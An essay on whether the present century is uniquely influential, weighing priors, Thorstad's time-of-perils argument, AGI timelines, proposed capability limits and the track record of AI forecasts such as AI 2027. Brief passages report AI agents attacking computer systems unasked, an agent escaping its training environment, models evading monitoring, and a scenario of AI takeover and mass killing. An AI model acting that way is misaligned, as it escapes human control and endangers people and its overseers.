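MacAskill posted an earlier version of the essay online in 2019, titled *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and Toby Ord replied in the comments. Ord thinks that the argument depends mostly on its prior, and that giving every century an equal chance is the wrong prior. Extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once, so if it happens early, it can't happen in a later century. Earlier centuries should therefore start with a higher probability.

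Ord estimates the probability by supposing that each period has the same unknown chance of bringing the decisive event. After *n* periods without one, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next period a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century would be 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to count people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by that count the coming century is about a twentieth of human history, and the chance is about 5%. A variant of the formula that he favors halves this to 2.5%.

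MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first human would have had to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The result also depends on when the count starts. If it starts with the industrial revolution, about two centuries ago, the rule gives this century a 25% chance. Ord replied that he would not apply the rule to every superlative, only where one event rules out later ones or where nobody knows how large the population will be. He also objected that MacAskill's approach implies that extinction in the next century is almost impossible, before anyone has examined any dangers.

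Ord and MacAskill were partly answering different questions, as MacAskill pointed out. Ord's prior concerns whether the decisive event will happen this century, while MacAskill asks whether people alive now can do more about the future than anyone else. A decisive event might come when nobody can affect it, or work done a century earlier might prevent it. Ord's 5% is therefore a better starting point for his own question than for MacAskill's.

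Karnofsky starts from a prior between these extremes. He supposes that humanity will launch a galaxy-wide civilization sometime in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about one chance in a thousand of mattering most for the launch. He says that, without further evidence, this makes his own estimate about a hundred times too high. That understates the gap, because raising a probability of one in a thousand to 15% takes a Bayes factor of about 176, and raising it to 30% takes about 428.

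The table shows how much the choice of prior matters.

| Starting assumption | Prior for this century | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 equally likely centuries | 0.01% | About 1,100 |
| Laplace's rule, counting 2,000 past centuries | 0.05% | About 220 |
| Karnofsky's 1,000 centuries | 0.1% | 111 |
| Ord's preferred formula, counting people | 2.5% | About 4 |
| Laplace's rule, counting people | 5% | About 2 |

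Someone who is unsure which row is right can combine them. Giving the last row a one-in-five chance and the first row the rest produces a combined prior of about 1%, which requires a factor of about 11. MacAskill's objection therefore does not prove that the claim is almost certainly false. But it does show that Karnofsky needs good evidence under most of these assumptions, because pointing out that the present is unusual will not supply a factor of a hundred.

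Mogensen (2022) argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's definition of the hinge, as the most influential time in an astronomically long history, assumes that humanity survives. People who knew they lived at such a time would know that extinction was not coming soon, and so would have no urgent reason to prevent it. Parfit's meaning was nearly the opposite, because by the hinge he meant a time when survival is in doubt.

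The possibility of extinction changes the prior probability that this century is the most important. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last and a 90% chance that history will run for 10,000 centuries, counting this one. Mogensen points out that the prior should be the average of the chances in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000, or just over 10%. It would be a mistake to divide 1 by the expected number of centuries, about 9,000, which would give a prior of only 1 in 9,000.

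Nearly all of that 10% comes from the case in which no later century exists, which makes ours the most influential by default. But a century can be the last without its people having any influence over the outcome, as with the asteroid that no rocket can reach. Mogensen's correction shows that a long expected future is not grounds for dismissing the risk of extinction, but it does not show that people can reduce the risk. In a note added in 2020, MacAskill had already restated the claim he was disputing as a joint one, that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future follows. In this example, giving each century an equal chance still puts the probability of that joint claim at less than 1 in 10,000.

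Mogensen's objections are more damaging to the argument about the educated European. MacAskill's evidence is mostly that people today are more influential than people in the past, which is itself a claim that the present is special. Mogensen also asks what counts as investment. MacAskill includes time spent recruiting more altruists, but it is unclear whether he would include money spent on it. If the good people could do by investing has risen as fast as the good they could do directly, the historical trend gives no reason to prefer saving.

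For most purposes, this century does not have to be the most important one. Karnofsky says he cares more about whether his series points to badly neglected problems than about whether its title is true. MacAskill objects that if some later time will be more influential, altruists could save their resources for it. Saving works only if people survive to use what was saved. If extinction is a real possibility this century and people can prevent it, they have good reason to try, even if a later century matters more.

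### Why high risk lowers the stakes

Many people who think extinction is likely also think that preventing it is astronomically important, because billions of years of life could follow. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that these beliefs are in tension. If the risk stays high, humanity will probably not last long even after surviving this century, so there is less future to save.

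His simplest model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, *v*, and every century the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of this century and all later ones is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only 4*v*. At 0.1%, it is 999*v*.

Now suppose that people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival brings this century's value plus the expected value of the later ones, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

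*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Removing a given fraction of this century's risk gains the same amount whether the risk is high or low. With a risk of 20%, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.02 × 5*v*, or 0.1*v*. If the risk were 2%, removing a tenth of it would also gain 0.1*v*. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain no more than *v*, the value of one century.

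A tenth of a century of all human life is still a far larger benefit than most projects could achieve. But it is not astronomical, and people who can reduce the risk only slightly can no longer appeal to trillions of future lives. In Thorstad's example, removing a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

More generous assumptions don't raise the gain much either while the risk stays at 20%. If each century is worth more than the last in equal steps, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5*v*. Removing a tenth of the risk in every century gains only five-ninths of *v*, because most of the risk remains. With quadratic growth and a risk of 0.2%, the gain is almost 50,000*v*, but a risk that low contradicts the belief that the present is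 very dangerous.

A person can hold both beliefs only by assuming that the danger will pass. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth *v* + 999*v*, or 1,000*v*. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points therefore gains 0.02 × 1,000*v*, or 20*v*. That is two hundred times the gain with constant risk, although the action and the present danger are the same.

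The dangerous period also has to be short. With the same figures, the gain is 16*v* if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8*v* if it lasts ten and 0.4*v* if it lasts twenty. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do everything she can to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

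The case for astronomical stakes therefore holds only if this century's high risk is part of a time of perils that will end soon and be followed by very little risk.

### Whether the danger would pass

Sagan thought the danger came from technology outrunning wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will mature, becoming more patient, prudent and unified. Thorstad replies that neither explains how greater wisdom or maturity would reduce the risk enough. In the example above, it has to fall by a factor of 200. Unity alone would not reduce it that much. If every country merged into one, a government that had protected 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many to protect, and so at most twenty times the reason to reduce the risk. For China and India, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the factor would be less than seven.

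Parfit's reason was that people would spread to other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. Spreading out would protect well against asteroids, but MacAskill puts the yearly chance of a major collision at only about one in a hundred million. He also notes that a superintelligence able to kill everyone on one planet would not find it much harder to kill everyone on two. Ord estimates existential risk this century at one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from misaligned superintelligence, so settling Mars would leave most of the danger in place.

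In 2020, four years before he predicted AGI by 2027, Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic argument that risk should first rise and then fall toward zero. As societies grow richer, more consumption adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the risk in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them toward it. He also objects that Aschenbrenner assumes societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although every country has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

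The remaining argument is that AI itself could end the danger, for example if a single system or government gained enough control to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this only in a note and sets it aside as too large for his paper. It matters more than the other arguments for AI warnings, however, because it explains why the period of danger might be short and how the event that poses the greatest danger could also end it. But the argument depends on something close to the lock-in that Karnofsky calls a weak point in his series. If rival AI systems keep competing and inventing new weapons, the risk could stay high even after people have survived the first superintelligence.

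Even a small chance of a time of perils can affect the calculation. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% per century after this one, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%. If the risk does fall, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 200*v*, so the expected gain is about 2.1*v*, twenty-one times what it would be if the risk were sure to stay high. This is a serious reply to Thorstad, but almost the whole result comes from the 1% chance, and nobody has a good way to tell whether that number should be 1% or a hundredth of that.

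### Believing that one's own age is special

Religious prophets have often told their listeners that they live at the turning point of history. Hesychius thought that the eclipse and invasions of his lifetime were the signs Jesus had described. Secular examples are just as easy to find. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser who urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer the rival states at once because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages."

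This history shows how often people reach the belief when it is false. In his 2019 post, MacAskill supposes that people at the real hinge would certainly see apparent evidence of it. If people in one of the past hundred centuries also saw evidence that seemed strong but was misleading, the chance of seeing it in an ordinary century is about 1%, and the Bayes factor is 100. He calls that estimate generous to the claim, and his own list of candidates includes the lifetimes of Moses, the Buddha, Jesus and Muhammad, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars. If people in ten of the hundred centuries saw such evidence, the factor would be only 10. If 10,000 centuries were equally likely to be the hinge before considering the evidence, that factor would raise the probability for our century from 0.01% to 0.1%.

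So the resemblance to prophecy is a good reason to give little weight to the mere impression that the present is decisive. But it isn't evidence that the impression is false, since people living at a decisive time would presumably have it too. It also doesn't weaken evidence that earlier believers lacked, which critics have to answer on its merits. Hesychius pointed to an eclipse, which happens in every century, but Karnofsky can point to a rate of growth that no earlier age reached and to machines that can do some of the work of research.

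Karnofsky accepts that most people who have thought their own cause hugely important must have been wrong. He says what matters is whether the arguments and the people making them are better this time, and that someone who has read so far into his series is well placed to judge. That last claim is doubtful, because people who find a series unconvincing tend to stop reading, so those who reach the later parts are more likely than average to agree with it. Knowing the arguments well is also not enough to make someone a good judge of them, since a prophet's followers know his arguments better than outsiders do.

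People can also be right that they live at an important moment but wrong that it is unique. The king Li Si advised did conquer the other states, in 221 BC, and became the first emperor of China. His dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, and another ruler had reunited the country by 202 BC.

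## Whether a short time left calls for haste

People can subtract the time the work takes from the time left only if they know when AGI will arrive. Nobody does, so they have to use probabilities instead. Surprisingly, this can mean that a nearer danger gives people less reason to hurry with a slow project.

### What waiting costs

Suppose engineers need five years to build a safeguard, and it helps only if they finish before AGI arrives. AGI has a 30% chance of arriving before year 5, a 25% chance of arriving between years 5 and 8, and a 45% chance of arriving later. If the engineers start today, they have a 70% chance of finishing in time. If they wait three years, they finish in year 8 and the chance falls to 45%.

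Waiting changes the result only in the middle 25% of cases, where AGI arrives between year 5 and year 8. If it arrives earlier, the safeguard is too late even if work starts now, and if it arrives later, the engineers finish in time either way. In general, when a project takes *L* years, delaying it by *d* years lowers the chance of finishing in time by the probability that AGI arrives between year *L* and year *L* + *d*.

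Shorter timelines make quick projects more urgent, but they can leave too little time for slow ones. If AGI is closer, the chances might be 60% before year 5, 15% between years 5 and 8, and 25% later. Starting at once would then succeed 40% of the time and waiting 25%, so waiting lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points instead of 25. The engineers would do better to look for a safeguard they can finish in a year. If 40 of the 60 points before year 5 fall between years 1 and 4, delaying a one-year project by three years would lower its chance of success by 40 points.

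An early point of no return makes the deadline earlier. If the original probabilities hold but people lose the power to install the safeguard two years before AGI, engineers who start today succeed only if AGI arrives after year 7. If the middle 25% is spread evenly over its three years, their chance of success drops from 70% to about 53%. If AGI has another 10% chance of arriving between years 8 and 10, waiting three years lowers their chance by about 18 points, so in this case an earlier deadline reduces the loss from waiting too.

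The example assumes that unfinished work is worthless, which may be true of a half-built safeguard but is rarely true of research or teaching. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for giving up projects that would end after the median date, as if late work would not count, and taking up worse ones. In the original example, the median falls between years 7 and 8, yet a project that ends in year 8 still has a 45% chance of being in time.

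In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to whether he should write another book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive by then, so the book has about a 4 in 5 chance of being in time. By transformative AI, he means AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because he expects it to last until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be left.

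### Whether delay would help

So far people have only been able to guess when superintelligence will arrive, but they may also be able to change the date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) was an early attempt to work out whether superintelligence would be safer if it arrived later.

Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it. A step risk comes all at once with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. If that superintelligence did what people wanted, it could protect them from most other dangers, so every year without it leaves them exposed to those dangers for longer.

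McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the state risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about three hundred times as much risk as it added, and a thousand years of waiting would add a risk of only about 3%.

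The best reason McAleese finds for speed is that other inventions may be dangerous too. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other risks from human activity total about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that building superintelligence sooner might reduce the total risk if those other dangers are greater than the danger from AI, or growing. His own figures make that conclusion hard to support. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is 0.08 points a year, about a twelfth of the one point he thinks a year of safety research gains. Building sooner would reduce the total risk only if the other dangers were concentrated in the next few years, or if safety research were much less productive than he supposes. The latter is a real possibility, since he calls his one-point estimate very uncertain.

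Delay could also make AI more dangerous. As computer hardware gets cheaper, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no money for safety staff. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang. A war during the delay could also wreck the cooperation that safety depends on. But genetic engineering might make people more intelligent in that time, which he thinks could help safety research more than it helped AI development. He recommends safety research above all else, because it is likely to help whether superintelligence comes early or late.

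He treats each year of research as equally useful on average. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks some years are far more useful than others. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that when people proposed a slowdown in 2023, the question was "what would you do with the extra time?" In his view, models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger.

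That is plausible for experiments on models, but other work, such as negotiating a treaty, takes years and needs no advanced model. Amodei also runs a company that would have had to slow down in 2023, so he has an interest in concluding that it was right not to.

### Spending now or saving for later

MacAskill's general argument for saving is that later people will know better how to help. That argument looks weaker if AGI might arrive before anyone spends the savings. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, calls rough, examines the choice by comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

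In the 2027 world, few other people would have had time to help and the risk of an AI takeover would be higher, so a given effort might achieve more. But with more time, resources can grow. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. People would also understand the problem better by then. Governments and other donors would be spending more on it, though, which would leave less for the movement to do.

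According to Forethought, the case for haste depends on what a person can offer. Researchers and policy experts who can start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines, because skilled people would be scarcer than money. Donors have more influence if AI arrives later, because new organizations need time to grow before they can use large sums. A donor might also be able to pay for thousands of AI researchers.

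Forethought also estimates that, if people avoid a takeover, the future would be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. At 50%, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 world for the earlier date to matter more. If she also thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027, she would have to cut it by more than three points. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about which governments and companies would hold power, so it is less reliable than the observation that money takes longer to use than skill.

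Saving is also different from putting work off. Recruiting students or supporting early-career politicians produces results only after many years, so people who expect AGI in 2045 may still need to begin now. Detailed plans that use existing safety methods are most valuable if AGI comes soon.

### Stop, race or give up

People who believe little time is left draw opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt, while Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. Others hear that the end is a few years away and decide that nothing they do could matter.

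Amodei combines the first two responses. In September 2026 he described a swarm of AI agents that had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and warned that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He used this to argue for slower progress. But in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

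An example shows how both positions can be reasonable. Suppose a leading company has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it rushes, and a 20% chance if it takes another year. A reckless rival would have a 40% chance. If the leader slows down alone, the rival has a 60% chance of finishing first, and the overall risk is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40%, or 32%. Rushing is slightly safer, at 30%. But if both companies slow down and the leader stays ahead, the risk falls to 20%. If the rival were further behind, with a 20% chance of overtaking the leader, slowing down alone would bring the risk to 24%, and the leader should slow down even without an agreement.

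The time left is roughly the same in every version. The right decision depends on how far behind the rival is, how much an extra year would improve safety, and whether an agreement would hold. Someone who argues for either a race or a halt only by saying that AGI is close has left out most of the argument.

Giving up requires an even stronger assumption, because a person would have to be almost certain both that the end was close and that no quicker work could help. A high chance of AGI before year 5 is a good reason to drop a particular five-year project, but it does not show that every useful project takes five years. Even with the shorter timeline in the first example, the engineers had a 40% chance of finishing in time.

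### Forecasts that assume full speed

Some forecasters now give dates only for a world in which companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 in that world, and thinks there is a 40% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to push AGI past 2030. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 50%, or 30%. An engineer planning a long project should use the 30%. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI down also needs the 50%, because it is the chance of AGI by 2030 if development continues at full speed.

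If a slowdown comes and 2030 passes without AGI, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong. A doctor may tell a patient that he will die within a year if he keeps drinking. If he stops and lives, his survival doesn't show whether she was right, because we don't know whether he would have died had he kept drinking.

AI development may already be slower than it could be. *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained.

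A careless forecaster could blame any failed forecast on a pause in AI development, even though a three-month pause at one company could hardly explain a three-year delay across the industry. Forecasters can guard against this by saying in advance what counts as full speed and how far a given slowdown would move their dates. Readers can also check whether progress before the slowdown matched the forecast.

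### Limits on ability instead of dates

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a rule that does not depend on predicting a date. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. As Constantin reports, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do, but Altman and Brockman do not say where it should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits." The criticism is fair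 because the proposal gives no number, but a limit that rises only when safeguards improve could still stop a company that had no safeguards.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so better models score lower. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which here is about 2.3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) welcomes the measure but notes that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into units differently and test on different data.

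Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, but before reinforcement learning uses rewards to teach it to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

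Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. Limiting only pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. He also wants companies to track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He found that the ability of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as that of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, an advance that now takes one year would take almost two under a cap. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and companies that could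 no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else, which would shorten the delay.

Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the delay finding better ways to train models. Progress might then jump when the limit rose. McAleese had a similar fear about cheap hardware piling up during a pause.

If every company obeyed a good limit, none could build AGI until the engineers had finished their five-year safeguard. That would remove the 30% chance of being too late, and the engineers would no longer need to know when AGI would otherwise arrive. But companies would have to agree on the limit, and on a measure that tracks the danger, before anyone exceeded it, so timing still matters for reaching that agreement. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as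 early as 2027.

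## The record of AI forecasts and their revisions

Religious groups whose predicted date has passed often announce a later one, and skeptics suspect AI forecasters of the same habit. According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. One way to test this is to subtract the year a forecast was made from the year it predicts, which gives the number of years remaining. That number falls by one each year if forecasters keep to one date, and stays the same if the date recedes by a year each year. It falls by more than one each year if forecasters keep concluding that the event is closer than they thought.

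### Forecasts before 2013

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, predicted with Allen Newell in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The statistician I. J. Good made a more cautious forecast the same year. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", able to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, before the century ended. Simon's forecast failed in 1985. Good's failed too, but this counts less against him because he may have given almost even odds of being wrong. He also thought the matter urgent, though for the opposite reason to today's warnings. His paper began by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998, according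 to the writer James Barrat, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That range has four years left. It is wide enough to be fairly easy to hit, but unlike an undated claim, it can be proved wrong.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 forecasts of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest an audience but far enough off that few people will remember the forecast when it falls due. Armstrong and Sotala also compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies, and found no sign that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI just before their own deaths,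 in time to benefit from it. They also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like amateurs', but in 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The clustering of forecasts at around twenty years ahead suggests that the joke about AI always being twenty years away was largely fair up to 2012, and that forecasters based their dates more on what felt comfortably distant than on how far the research had come. It does not show that any one person kept moving a date, since the forecasters of 1965 and 2012 were mostly different people.

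### The scenario and its model

The best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about an invented company, OpenBrain. The company goes from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to AI that does all its coding in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, the companies race ahead and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, developers slow down and regain control, and a small group of technology magnates and government officials ends up with power.

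The story was based on a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", better and faster at programming than the best human engineers. The forecasters estimated the date in two ways. The first used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and measures the length of coding tasks they can complete, counted in the time a person would need. The forecasters projected that length forward until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The second method projected when AI would reach top scores on a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for the gaps between such tests and real work. A separate forecast estimated how quickly AI coders could speed up research until superintelligence followed.

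A blogger and physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model in June 2025. His most damaging point concerned a curve to which the forecasters gave part of the weight, in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

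On this curve, AI can complete tasks of any length within about four years, whatever it can do today. Suppose a superhuman coder must handle tasks that take a person a month. If AI starts from 15-minute tasks, it gets there in about 31 months. Starting from 15-second tasks adds only nine months, whereas it would add thirty if the doublings were steady. The forecast therefore depends little on what AI can do now and mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, for which the evidence was thin.

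Eli Lifland, who led the work on the model, accepted some of the criticisms and revised it. That July he moved his own median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

### Why the title said 2027

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, that median was 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the scenario's co-authors writes that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians up to the early 2030s, and the co-author suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with events probably unfolding more slowly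 in reality.

Detailed stories also tend to predict events too early because a writer who chooses the likeliest duration for each step can still underestimate the total. Suppose a story has three independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking four. The writer would have the story finish in three years, but the chance that all three steps go quickly is 0.6³, or 22%. There is a 78% chance that the story takes longer, and the likeliest total is six years, at 43%.

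In November 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note to the AI 2027 scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Two months afterwards Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists errors in newspaper stories about the group's supposed retreat. Reporters had implied that the group was once confident of 2027. They had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which makes any change look bigger, and had credited Kokotajlo with dates from the group's website that came from Lifland's more conservative settings.

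The errors persisted into October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. He had actually moved it from 2028 to the end of 2030, about two and a half years instead of seven. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It also chose a title that almost every reader would take as a prediction.

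### The years remaining

The group has published its members' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, going back to 2018. It defines AGI as what it now calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives Kokotajlo's median at each forecast and how many years away it was.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Years remaining |
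|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | 52 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3 |

The first two rows are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance by 2040 but no median, so the group worked one out from that figure. His November 2020 forecast was for the point of no return, which could come before or after AGI.

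These forecasts have not kept the date a constant twenty years away. The median moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2022, then stayed the same for two years while the time remaining shrank. But between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved about three and a half years later, more than the one year needed to stay the same distance away. A skeptic who saw only that period would have had good reason to say the date was resetting. By April 2026, he was moving it earlier again.

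Lifland started out more skeptical. In 2021 his median was 2060, partly because he thought that people who work on AI safety are disproportionately those who expect AGI soon. A year later, after AI did much better than he had predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, he moved his median to 2050. The time left until his median date fell from 39 years in 2021 to 14.5 in January 2024 and 6 in April 2025, then rose to 9 by January 2026. His date and Kokotajlo's have usually moved in the same direction, but they work together and share a model, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

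Forecasters can have good reason to move a date later. If a year passes without the predicted event, that year is ruled out, and the median should move later unless other evidence offsets this. But a forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to move later, she should do so now. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times by November. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, a series of seven would change direction at most once about 11% of the time. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that he moves only part of the way each time new evidence comes in.

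### From coders to researchers

For most of 2026 the group's forecasts centered on a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This definition is based on usefulness at work rather than a test score, but no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders will have trouble telling when the definition has been met.

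In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, down from five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder must manage with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this lower requirement accounts for about six months of the change in his forecast.

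By August the group preferred another measure, coding uplift, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The date depends a good deal on the starting figure. Employees at Anthropic had reported an average uplift of 4, whereas METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2 but thought its result was too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029.

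### Grading the scenario

Kokotajlo's group also checks the scenario against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities they could measure were progressing about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. They had predicted that the top score on a well-known software engineering test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. They thought most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

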